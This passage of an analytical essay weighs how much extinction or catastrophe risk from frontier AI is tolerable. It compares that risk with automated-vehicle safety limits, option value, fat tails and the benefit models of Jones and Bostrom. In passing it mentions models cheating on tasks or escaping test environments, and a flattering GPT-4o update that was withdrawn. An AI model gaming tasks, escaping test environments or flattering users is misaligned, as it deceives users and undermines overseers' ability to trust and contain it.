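Physicists faced a similar question during the Second World War, when some of them worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes a limit reportedly set by Arthur Compton, who led one of the Manhattan Project's laboratories. According to the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 account of their conversation, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower.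 Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later denied that there had ever been such a probability and said ignition was impossible. Bethe's denial concerns the size of the risk, and Compton, who lived until 1962, never disputed Buck's account of the limit.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. For that population, the neutral formula with the vehicle total would have given a limit of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is close to Compton's only by coincidence. His limit applied to a single wartime project, while the vehicle total applies anew each year. Compton thought the alternative to the project might be a Nazi victory, and told Buck that even that would be better than risking the end of mankind.

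The question came up again in 1999, when newspapers reported that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the planet. One group of physicists calculated that the risk was at most two in 100 million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Another group first described its bounds as comfortable, then removed that description and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

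The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that these bounds were not small for a catastrophe of that size. Two in 100 million meant 120 expected deaths over ten years, and Kent thought nobody would approve the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Working from radiation safety standards, he proposed a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future lives also count. With today's population, 10⁻¹⁵ a year is one expected death in 125,000 years. A neutral planner could reach the same limit simply by starting from a very small total of expected deaths.

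At the other extreme, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is quoted by AI Impacts as saying that the acceptable risk from AI "might be as high as" 2% if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions.

| Source of the limit | Tolerated chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2%, once | 160 million |
| US driving, exponent of 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ a year | 10,000 a year |
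| Compton | 3 × 10⁻⁶, once | 7,000 |
| Russell | 10⁻⁸ a year | 80 a year |
| One fleet, exponent of 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year | 1 a year |
| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |

Most of this disagreement is about what AI is worth and which existing risk to compare it with. The engineer writing for MIRI shows how much benefits and consent can matter with the example of NASA, which accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission because the astronauts know the danger and think the work is worth it. Most of the people a frontier model might kill have not agreed to the risk.

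The same engineer compares Compton's limit with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5 to 10%, more than 10,000 times the limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut this risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in safety research by another factor of ten. Together, they would reduce a 5% risk to between one in 2,000 and one in 20,000, which is still at least 16 times Compton's limit.

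## What do irreversible harm and unknown probabilities add to the case?

A planner who weighs every death equally still has a reason to delay an irreversible release if the delay would show whether the release is dangerous. Vehicle faults seldom justify such a delay, because a company can recall its cars. Unknown probabilities are another reason for caution with frontier models. Crash records can show that a fleet meets the EU's example figure, but no record could show that the yearly chance of extinction is below one in 100 million.

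### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells Arrow and Fisher's example of officials who must either preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it, without yet knowing how valuable either use will be. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they cannot log it this year and preserve it next year. It is therefore worth giving something up to wait for better information.

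Suppose that releasing a frontier model would save 10,000 lives through new medicines, but has a 10% chance of also causing 80,000 deaths. Releasing it now would save an expected net 10,000 − 0.1 × 80,000 = 2,000 lives, so a planner who had to decide today would release it. Now suppose that waiting a year would mean losing 4,000 of the lives the model could save, but would reveal for certain whether it was dangerous. There is a 90% chance that the planner would then release it and save 6,000 people, and a 10% chance that they would cancel it. Waiting would save an expected 0.9 × 6,000 = 5,400 lives.

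Either of two changes to the example would reverse the answer. If the developer could withdraw the model quickly enough to limit the loss to 10,000 deaths, releasing it now would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9. If withdrawal were impossible but nobody learned anything during the year, releasing the model after the delay would be worth 6 − 0.1 × 80 = −2. Cancelling it would be worth 0, which is still worse than releasing it at once.

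| Situation | Release now | Wait a year | Chance of danger above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal, waiting reveals the danger | 2 | 5.4 | 5.4% |
| Withdrawal limits the loss to 10 | 9 | 5.4 | Waiting is never better |
| No withdrawal, waiting teaches nothing | 2 | −2, or 0 if cancelled | Waiting is never better |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let X be the value of going ahead after the delay, which is uncertain today. The option value is

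E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0),

where E means the average over all possibilities. The first term is the value of learning X and then choosing, and the second is the value of choosing blindly. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the truth can always ignore it. In the example it is 5.4 − 0 = 5.4. Fisher emphasises that the result doesn't depend on risk aversion, so it needs no aversion exponent above 1.

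Economists who study business investment measure the option's value slightly differently. They compare waiting with the best plan that ignores learning, which here is to release the model now, so they would value the option at 5.4 − 2 = 3.4. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they agree only when waiting would be the best choice even without learning.

A year of testing would rarely establish whether a model is dangerous. If the tests never flagged a safe model but caught a dangerous one only half the time, the chance of releasing a dangerous model after the delay would be 5%, and the result would be 6 − 80 = −74. Waiting would then be worth 5.4 − 0.05 × 74 = 1.7, slightly less than releasing the model at once. The tests would have to catch at least 54% of dangerous models to justify the delay. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore explain what people would learn during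 it.

### Recalls, hosted models and released weights

For most vehicle faults, withdrawal limits the loss. After two of its cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix, Waymo corrected the software on its whole fleet within about a month. A recall can't reverse earlier deaths, but it can prevent more. Waymo discovered the fault by driving, so it would have learned little by keeping the cars in a garage. Developers learn more from running a small fleet on public roads, as the EU's small-series scheme allows, than from waiting, and the fleet's size limits the damage.

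Some frontier model releases are easier to reverse than others. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because users reached the model through OpenAI's own service and the company could change what they received. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that ability. Option value is therefore a reason to offer a model as a hosted service first and to release the weights later, if at all. This approach sacrifices less of the model's benefit than withholding it from everyone, since most of its users would still benefit.

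A hosted model can still do harm that withdrawing it doesn't stop. If it helped someone make a contagious pathogen, closing that person's account afterwards would not end the epidemic. Withdrawing a model helps only if the developer notices the danger before the harm becomes self-sustaining.

If the possible loss in the example were all eight billion people, a delay that was certain to reveal the danger would be worthwhile whenever the chance of extinction exceeded about one in two million. At that chance, the expected deaths from extinction equal the 4,000 deaths that the delay would cause.

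These results apply to all-or-nothing choices. When a planner can choose how much to invest or deploy, irreversibility doesn't always favour doing less at first. A limited release might reveal a danger that laboratory tests would miss, in which case a planner who waited would lose that information as well as the benefits of release.

### Permanent harm and lost generations

Sunstein points out that every loss is in one sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but preventing it doesn't require a special principle. Permanence often matters only because it makes a harm larger. A lake that stays poisoned for a century hurts more people than one that recovers in a year. A planner who has already counted those people should not also add a penalty for permanence. Option value is separate, because it depends on whether people could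 learn something and change course.

Sunstein also considers losses that are permanent and unique, such as the disappearance of elephants or tigers. People who mourn a species don't think any amount of money could replace it. Many would say the same about the end of humanity. But Sunstein concedes that no particular policy follows from this idea. A regulator who accepts that extinction would be a unique loss still has to decide how much risk of it to tolerate.

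After a permanent loss of control over AI systems, people might go on being born for thousands of years without any say in how they live. Extinction would instead prevent future people from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether their absence would be a loss, and the answer could greatly change how strict a limit should be. When Adrian Kent counted future lives, his proposed limit on the annual risk from collider experiments fell from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²², making it ten million times stricter.

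A planner who gives no weight to people who will never exist would reject that tightening, but should still accept the option value of a delay, because the eight billion people alive today are enough to justify it.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) turns option value into a rule called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people gather information. Richard Posner similarly argued that modest emissions cuts now would make it cheaper to stop global warming later if it proved severe. For frontier AI, the premium might be the benefits that people forgo while a developer keeps a model's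 weights private.

The main difficulty is that precautions can cause irreversible losses too. Sunstein gives the example of a country that burns less coal to protect the climate but comes to depend on nuclear power, which could cause permanent harm of its own. The OECD notes that spending on special equipment is irreversible when the equipment has only one use, so a government that rushes into a policy may also lose an option.

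Delay can also cause deaths. If automated vehicles did all the driving in the United States at the EU's example rate, about 29,000 fewer people would die each year. A rule that delayed this change by a year would therefore lead to about 29,000 deaths, which repealing the rule could not reverse. In the frontier model example, if waiting meant losing 8,000 of the 10,000 lives instead of 4,000, it would be worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the planner should release the model at once. Sunstein accepts that the right choice depends entirely on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

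Deaths caused by a delay are permanent, but a government can reverse the delay itself the following year, with better information, and the survivors can still benefit from the technology. After extinction, nobody could change course. A permanent ban would be closer to irreversible, particularly if researchers left the field and their knowledge was lost. Option value therefore supports a pause with a set review date more clearly than it supports a ban.

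### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The planner in the example knew there was a 10% chance of danger. The economist Martin Weitzman asked what to do about disasters whose probability nobody knows. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) begins with 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Together they suggested about a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. Weitzman raised these temperatures to 10°C and 20°C to allow for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost might release. He called his estimates "unbelievably crude", but thought that better ones were not available.

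Observations of ordinary years are weak evidence about extremes. Suppose engineers believe that the highest flood of each year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre. A flood six metres above the average then has a chance of about one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really three metres, the probability rises to about one in 4,400, more than 200,000 times higher. The engineers' forecasts for normal years would hardly change.

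This kind of uncertainty gives a probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. If the probability falls slowly enough, the largest disasters account for most of the expected harm. The table assumes that an activity causes a disaster with 1,000 deaths once in 100 years, and adds disasters with 10,000 deaths, 100,000 deaths and so on up to a billion.

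| Each tenfold rise in deaths makes a disaster | Expected deaths a year from disasters with 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths a year from disasters with a billion deaths | Total for all seven sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 10 | 0.00001 | 11 |
| 10 times rarer | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 5 times rarer | 10 | 640 | 1,270 |

If disasters become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, an analyst can ignore those that kill more than 10,000 people and still estimate total expected deaths almost correctly. But half of the expected deaths come from the worst disaster, which nobody has observed, if disasters become only five times rarer with each increase.

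In Weitzman's dismal theorem, people's wellbeing falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the probability distribution of outcomes has a fat enough tail at that extreme, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost anything to make such a collapse slightly less likely. Weitzman avoids this absurd conclusion by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a human life. How much society should give up then depends heavily on that value, which is presumably very large.

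Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows how much the theorem assumes. In a simplified version, the probability of consumption near some very low level c is proportional to cᵏ, where a small k means a fat tail. Utility is −c^(1−α), where α is greater than 1 and a large α means a strong aversion to poverty. The expected loss is finite if

k + 2 − α > 0.

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1, so the loss is finite. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5, so the loss is infinite. A fat tail therefore produces an infinite loss only if aversion to poverty is also strong.

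Nordhaus also objects that, under the theorem, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Placing a finite value on survival avoids this result. At $8 million per life, the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency once used, eight billion lives are worth $64 quadrillion. If the chance of impact were one in ten billion, deflecting the asteroid would be worth about $6.4 million.

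According to Rheinberger and Treich, much of the later debate has been about the utility function. Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the approach than to its technical details. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities governments should consider at all.

The infinite version of the theorem does not apply to a limit on expected deaths. Even certain extinction would kill eight billion people, so expected deaths are finite unless the planner counts an endless future. The simpler lesson about fat tails still applies: a regulator who estimated the danger of frontier models from ordinary incidents might miss most of it.

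Nordhaus also points out that the theorem concerns how bad the risk is and contains no policy for reducing it. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, their danger should not affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence. A limit on frontier models could prevent a disaster by stopping a release, but a single country's limit would do so only if developers elsewhere did not release a similar model. The regulator should count only the danger that the limit would remove.

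### When the calculation is wrong

An estimate that a risk is very small may rest on a mistaken argument, and people outside the field have to allow for that. In his talk *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson said that for a non-expert, the possibility that experts are wrong may be "a dominant part of the risk" of a complex technology.

Suppose a developer calculates that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. An outside reviewer thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, in which case the true risk might be one in 10,000. The reviewer's overall estimate is

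0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is about 100 times the developer's figure. If the developer refined its calculation and reported one in a trillion, the reviewer's estimate would barely change. The developer would do better to make an error less likely.

Errors could also make the estimate too high, but this matters much less for a tiny risk. The true risk cannot be below zero, so correcting such an error would lower the estimate by at most one in a billion. But if someone puts the yearly chance of extinction at 1%, a mistake in the reasoning could easily mean that the real chance is a thousand times smaller. Model error is therefore more a reason to distrust very low estimates than to raise every estimate.

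The chance that a safety argument is wrong also restricts how low a risk a developer could ever demonstrate. If the risk were one in 10,000 when the argument is wrong, meeting Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million would require at least 99.99% confidence in the argument. Meeting Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would allow only a one-in-100-billion chance of error, and nobody can have that much confidence in an argument about a new technology.

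Two separate safety arguments would help. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. But if both assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, both could fail because that assumption is false. This is called common-cause failure, and it is also a problem for fleets of cars.

### How much testing would be enough?

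Engineers can check whether automated vehicles meet a limit on deaths by driving them. If a fleet has no deaths in n hours, and deaths occur independently at a constant rate, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show that a fleet meets the EU's example figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would therefore need about 30 million hours without a death. At 33 miles an hour, that is about a billion miles, nearly four times the distance in Waymo's September results. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

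This test is demanding but feasible. A fleet of 2,300 cars driving 12 hours a day would finish it in three years if nobody died. Each software update slightly changes how the cars drive, so earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version. Engineers can partly make up for this by studying injuries and near misses, which are more common than deaths and so provide evidence sooner.

The same method is useless for extinction. Nobody would be left to record a failed test. It would also take about 300 million years without an extinction to show that the yearly chance is below one in 100 million. ChatGPT has existed for four years. Even if models had stayed the same, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%, with 95% confidence.

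The frequency of lesser disasters is also hard to test. To show that AI events with 1,000 deaths happen less than once in 100 years, a regulator would need about 300 years of experience. Near misses provide earlier evidence for vehicles because analysts know roughly how many injury crashes occur for each fatal one. They might do the same for AI, but nobody knows how many cases of a model cheating on a task or escaping a test environment correspond to one catastrophe.

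Some harms stay hidden even after they happen. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that gives 0.5% of them a very rare liver cancer. Doctors would soon notice the five victims. A second chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. Nobody would notice its five victims, because the number of cases would vary by nine or ten between such groups anyway. Deaths from automated vehicles are easy to notice, like the liver cancers, because someone investigates each crash. If chatbots slightly increased or reduced the number of suicides among hundreds of millions of users, the effect might be as hard to see as the extra lung cancers.

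Hansson argues that scientists rightly demand strong evidence before they accept a hypothesis, but that a government may act on weaker evidence when the stakes are high. A regulator could restrict a model after credible signs that it might help someone build a weapon, well before scientists would consider the danger proven.

### What risk models can estimate

Without a record of disasters, analysts have to estimate the risk piece by piece. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide this work into two steps. Analysts first describe how a hazard could lead to harm, stage by stage, and then estimate how likely each stage is and how much damage would follow. They can question experts in a structured way, run thousands of simulations with different assumptions, or use networks that show how one event changes the probability of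 another.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that such modelling for AI is "still in its infancy". Most published estimates measure what a model can do. A test might show that a model answers 80% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, but the number of deaths would also depend on who attempted an attack, what else they needed and how well the authorities responded. Existing scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out some of the steps between the model and the harm.

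Many studies also overlook connections between the stages. Suppose a scenario has five stages, and the estimate for each could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the overall estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12, but if they all go in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 243. This could easily happen if the estimates come from five experts who share an optimistic view of AI safeguards.

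The following spring, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still described a "lack of stable scientific consensus", which they attributed to the speed of technical change. They considered the methods for predicting misuse immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people instruct it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their models.

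Current methods can therefore compare two models on the same dangerous task, or estimate a range for the damage from one well-described kind of attack. These results help in deciding which safeguards to build first, but they don't give a yearly probability of civilisation-scale harm, because nobody can be sure the list of scenarios is complete. Expert surveys do produce such a probability, but they record experts' beliefs without testing them.

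Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. One such guarantee might be that no single failure can cause a disaster. Engineers can often give such guarantees because they designed each component and know what it does. AI developers train a model on data and cannot fully explain how it works, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems whose safety developers can prove.

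### Would tiny probabilities decide everything?

If a vast enough harm could justify strict limits at any probability, someone could block almost any technology by inventing a story in which it ends the world. Suppose a planner counts future people in the proportion that Kent's figures imply, so that extinction would mean the loss of 8 × 10¹⁶ lives. A 10⁻¹⁵ chance of extinction then equals 80 expected deaths. The planner should remove that chance rather than save 79 people from certain death, although nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from zero.

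Putting a finite value on survival is not enough to prevent this. Deflecting the asteroid with a one-in-ten-billion chance of impact is worth $6.4 million if the planner counts only living people. If the planner counts ten million others for each living person, deflection is worth $64 trillion, more than its $10 trillion cost.

One reply is that a frontier model might, as a remote possibility, cause extinction, but it might also prevent it by helping to stop a pandemic or an asteroid. If the only evidence for either possibility is that nobody can rule it out, a planner has no reason to think one more likely than the other. Vast stakes should affect the decision only when there is some evidence about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Such evidence might come from tests in which a model gives real help with a weapon.

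Supporters of strict frontier limits can also reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction comes to about 1% a year. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of some kind of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. Someone who accepts figures of this size doesn't need to appeal to future generations or fat tails to justify a strict limit. The objection is stronger against people who think the danger is almost certainly imaginary but want strict limits just in case.

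Regulators often treat a risk as negligible if its probability is below a set cut-off. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, collects examples from the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency does not require clean-up of an abandoned waste site if the lifetime cancer risk to a heavily exposed person is below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for people living near a reactor comes to a yearly risk of sudden death of about one in two million.

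Applying such cut-offs to frontier AI is risky because they concern the danger to one person. If 10,000 people live near a reactor and each faces a yearly risk of death of one in two million, the expected toll is 0.005 deaths a year. The same yearly probability of human extinction means 4,000 expected deaths a year. A cut-off that is reasonable for a reactor could therefore lead a regulator to ignore an AI risk with about a tenth as many expected deaths as American road traffic.

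A cut-off on the probability of extinction itself would have to be much lower, and it would still be arbitrary. A planner would have to treat a chance just above the cut-off as a serious danger and ignore one just below it. Adler finds it hard to justify cut-offs for a perfectly rational official, who could give an unlikely outcome a small weight instead.

Adler's better defence of cut-offs is that officials don't have time to examine every possibility. Someone estimating the danger of a chemical could draw infinitely many curves relating dose to disease, and has to ignore most of them. Similarly, an analyst of frontier AI cannot model every way a system might go wrong. But Adler adds that nobody has worked out which cut-offs save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause.

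To apply a cut-off, an official also needs to know whether a risk is above or below it. Toxicologists can judge this at least roughly for many chemicals by studying animals and exposed workers. When credible experts disagree about whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 100 or one in a billion, a regulator cannot use a cut-off of one in a million to decide whether to act.

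## Does consistency call for tighter frontier limits, looser vehicle limits, or both?

A society can consistently tighten limits on frontier models while loosening limits on automated vehicles. Crash records suggest that keeping safe automated vehicles off the road costs lives, while many experts estimate that the extinction risk from AI exceeds any limit a regulator could plausibly derive from vehicles. The most serious objections to tighter frontier limits are that AI's benefits could be enormous and that the danger might move to another country.

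### One rule, two numbers

To be consistent, a society has to apply the same rule to both technologies, but that rule can set a different limit for each. For example, drivers who go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see might drive at 110 km/h on a clear motorway and 30 km/h in fog.

Suppose a technology may cause at most one death for every two it prevents. Automated vehicles that replaced every human driver in the United States would prevent 39,254 deaths a year at the 2024 rate, so the rule would allow them to cause about 19,600. A frontier model that prevented 10,000 deaths a year through new medicines would be allowed to cause 5,000 expected deaths a year. If its only danger were human extinction, then with 8 billion people alive, the rule would allow a yearly extinction probability of at most one in 1.6 million.

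Other industries share a method for setting risk limits, though not necessarily the same limit. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* finds that in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

Supporters of tighter frontier limits can point out that Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk comes to about 1% a year, which is 8,000 times the limit a neutral planner would derive from the EU's example figure for vehicles. Current frontier laws set no numerical limit. Supporters of looser vehicle limits argue that whenever a rule keeps a safer automated car off the road, human drivers kill people who would otherwise have lived.

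One could also defend both regimes as they are, on the grounds that vehicle rules protect particular road users from extra danger, while frontier rules try to prevent disasters. If a fleet cut deaths among car occupants from 60 to 30 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 25, it would save a net 25 lives, yet pedestrians would have good reason to object. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites work against the "tyranny of net risk metrics", as well as work on automated vehicles and discrimination against people with low incomes.

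Different aims may explain why vehicle rules count deaths per hour and California's frontier law counts deaths per incident, but not why only the vehicle rules offer a figure for acceptable risk. People whom a frontier model might kill have as strong a claim to protection from extra danger as pedestrians do, so the aim behind the vehicle rules would support tighter frontier limits than the present ones.

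### What strict vehicle rules cost

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for automated vehicles. In all of them, early introduction saved more lives in the long run than waiting. In one example, automated cars went on sale in the United States in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average driver, and became about 90% safer by 2035. They saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators required nearly perfect cars, which arrived in 2040 and saved 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than under early introduction.

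In the model, cars improve by driving, so a strict rule delays their improvement as well as their sale. Kalra's spouse was president of a robotics company that worked on driverless vehicles, though RAND says neither he nor the company influenced the research.

Kalra warned that a single crash might provoke a backlash that halted the industry, and thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two examples. China froze robotaxi licences after a failure with no reported injuries, which makes this worry seem reasonable. But waiting would save more lives only if the backlash kept automated cars off the road for longer than the strict rule would.

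RAND's early scenario never happened, because nobody could buy such a car in 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since examined actual crashes from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a driver would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

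The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not disclose their mileage. If regulators loosened the vehicle limit for everyone, they would admit companies whose safety no outsider can check. They could instead relax the numerical limit but require every company to report its mileage, which would increase the burden of proof on companies.

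American companies often need a permit more than they need a looser safety limit. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, let Waymo's testing permit expire, and Governor Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside the city, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Such decisions lead to few additional deaths at first. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would replace driving that kills about 1.2 people, so keeping it out of one city for a year would lead to about one more death. But if such decisions delayed nationwide adoption by a year, they would eventually lead to the 29,000 deaths that a year of complete adoption would prevent.

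De Rugy (2026), in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, points out that nobody can name the people whom a safer car saves, so their survival never makes the news. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association shares Slotkin's view that society applies a double standard (GHSA, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Blame and novelty may explain this double standard better than catastrophe aversion does. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) discusses distrust of algorithms and drivers' inflated opinion of their own skill, and Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* observes that a robotaxi's mistake becomes a "referendum" on the technology.

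### Loosening the vehicle limit

If the EU loosened its example figure tenfold, to 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, the tolerated total for American driving would rise from 10,000 deaths a year to 100,000. The frontier limit derived from it would also rise tenfold, whatever the aversion exponent. Human drivers cause far fewer than 100,000 deaths a year, so nobody who wants to save lives would loosen the figure that far. Loosening it about fourfold would allow as many deaths as human drivers cause.

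| Tolerated vehicle deaths a year | Neutral limit on the yearly chance of extinction | A risk of 1% a year exceeds it by | A risk of 0.04% a year exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 times | 320 times |
| 39,254 (human drivers in 2024) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 times | 80 times |
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 800 times | 32 times |

With Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84, a tenfold loosening would bring the 0.04% risk from the Metaculus forecast just under the limit, but Hubinger's 1% would still be about 20 times too high. Someone can therefore accept the whole case for looser vehicle rules and still think frontier developers have far too much freedom.

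Strict vehicle rules don't by themselves justify strict limits on frontier models, because the vehicle rules may be too strict. The case for low limits on catastrophes also doesn't need the comparison with vehicles, since the common limit on individual risk, one in a million a year, gives nearly the same result as the top row of the table. If advocates of frontier limits rely on that comparison, opponents can easily reply that the rules for vehicles should be relaxed instead.

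### How much risk are the benefits worth?

A limit based on vehicles assumes that frontier AI is about as useful as road transport, but AI might be far more useful. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept if AI raises economic growth from about 2% a year now to 10%.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI carries a probability δ of extinction. A planner who weighs extra growth against the lives at risk should continue until

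v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption per person. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v starts at about 6.

If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner continues until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, after accepting a 4% risk of extinction. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the planner never starts.

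In a second model, extinction happens either as soon as society adopts AI or not at all. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
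| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little, while longer lives add much more. Even the lowest figure, 1.9%, is about 15,000 times the neutral limit derived from vehicles, although it applies only once and the vehicle-based limit applies every year.

Jones's planner is not catastrophe-averse, because the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, which could lower the acceptable risk. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* makes the planner risk-averse about population size. In the most cautious version, the acceptable risk falls from 30% to 8%. An 8% risk would still be extraordinary in any other industry, so Jones's planner and a strict regulator disagree mostly about the benefits.

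People may also disagree because they have different amounts to gain. With γ at 2, an American with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse. People in poor countries might accept even more risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers an even larger benefit. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy if

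(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

These thresholds compare having AI with never having it. Even if a 28% risk is better than never having AI, that alone doesn't justify accepting it when another year of work would reduce it to 20%. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Bostrom models such delays and finds that when the initial risk is high, the best wait is typically a few years. For many settings, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

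Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a planner trying to minimize deaths should roughly be willing to pause for a year if that would lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4%. Large benefits also don't justify neglecting safety spending, because *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that reducing the risk of extinction is worth paying for even when that risk is low.

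The benefits objection is much stronger against strict limits on smaller disasters. Halving the world's death rate, as in Jones's model, would save about 31 million lives a year, while weekly disasters that each killed 1,000 people would kill 52,000 a year. A planner who had to accept both the benefits and the disasters or neither should accept both. But a developer can often refuse to help with weapons while still helping with medicine, and a limit would give it a reason to find safeguards that separate the two.

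### Could faster progress be safer?

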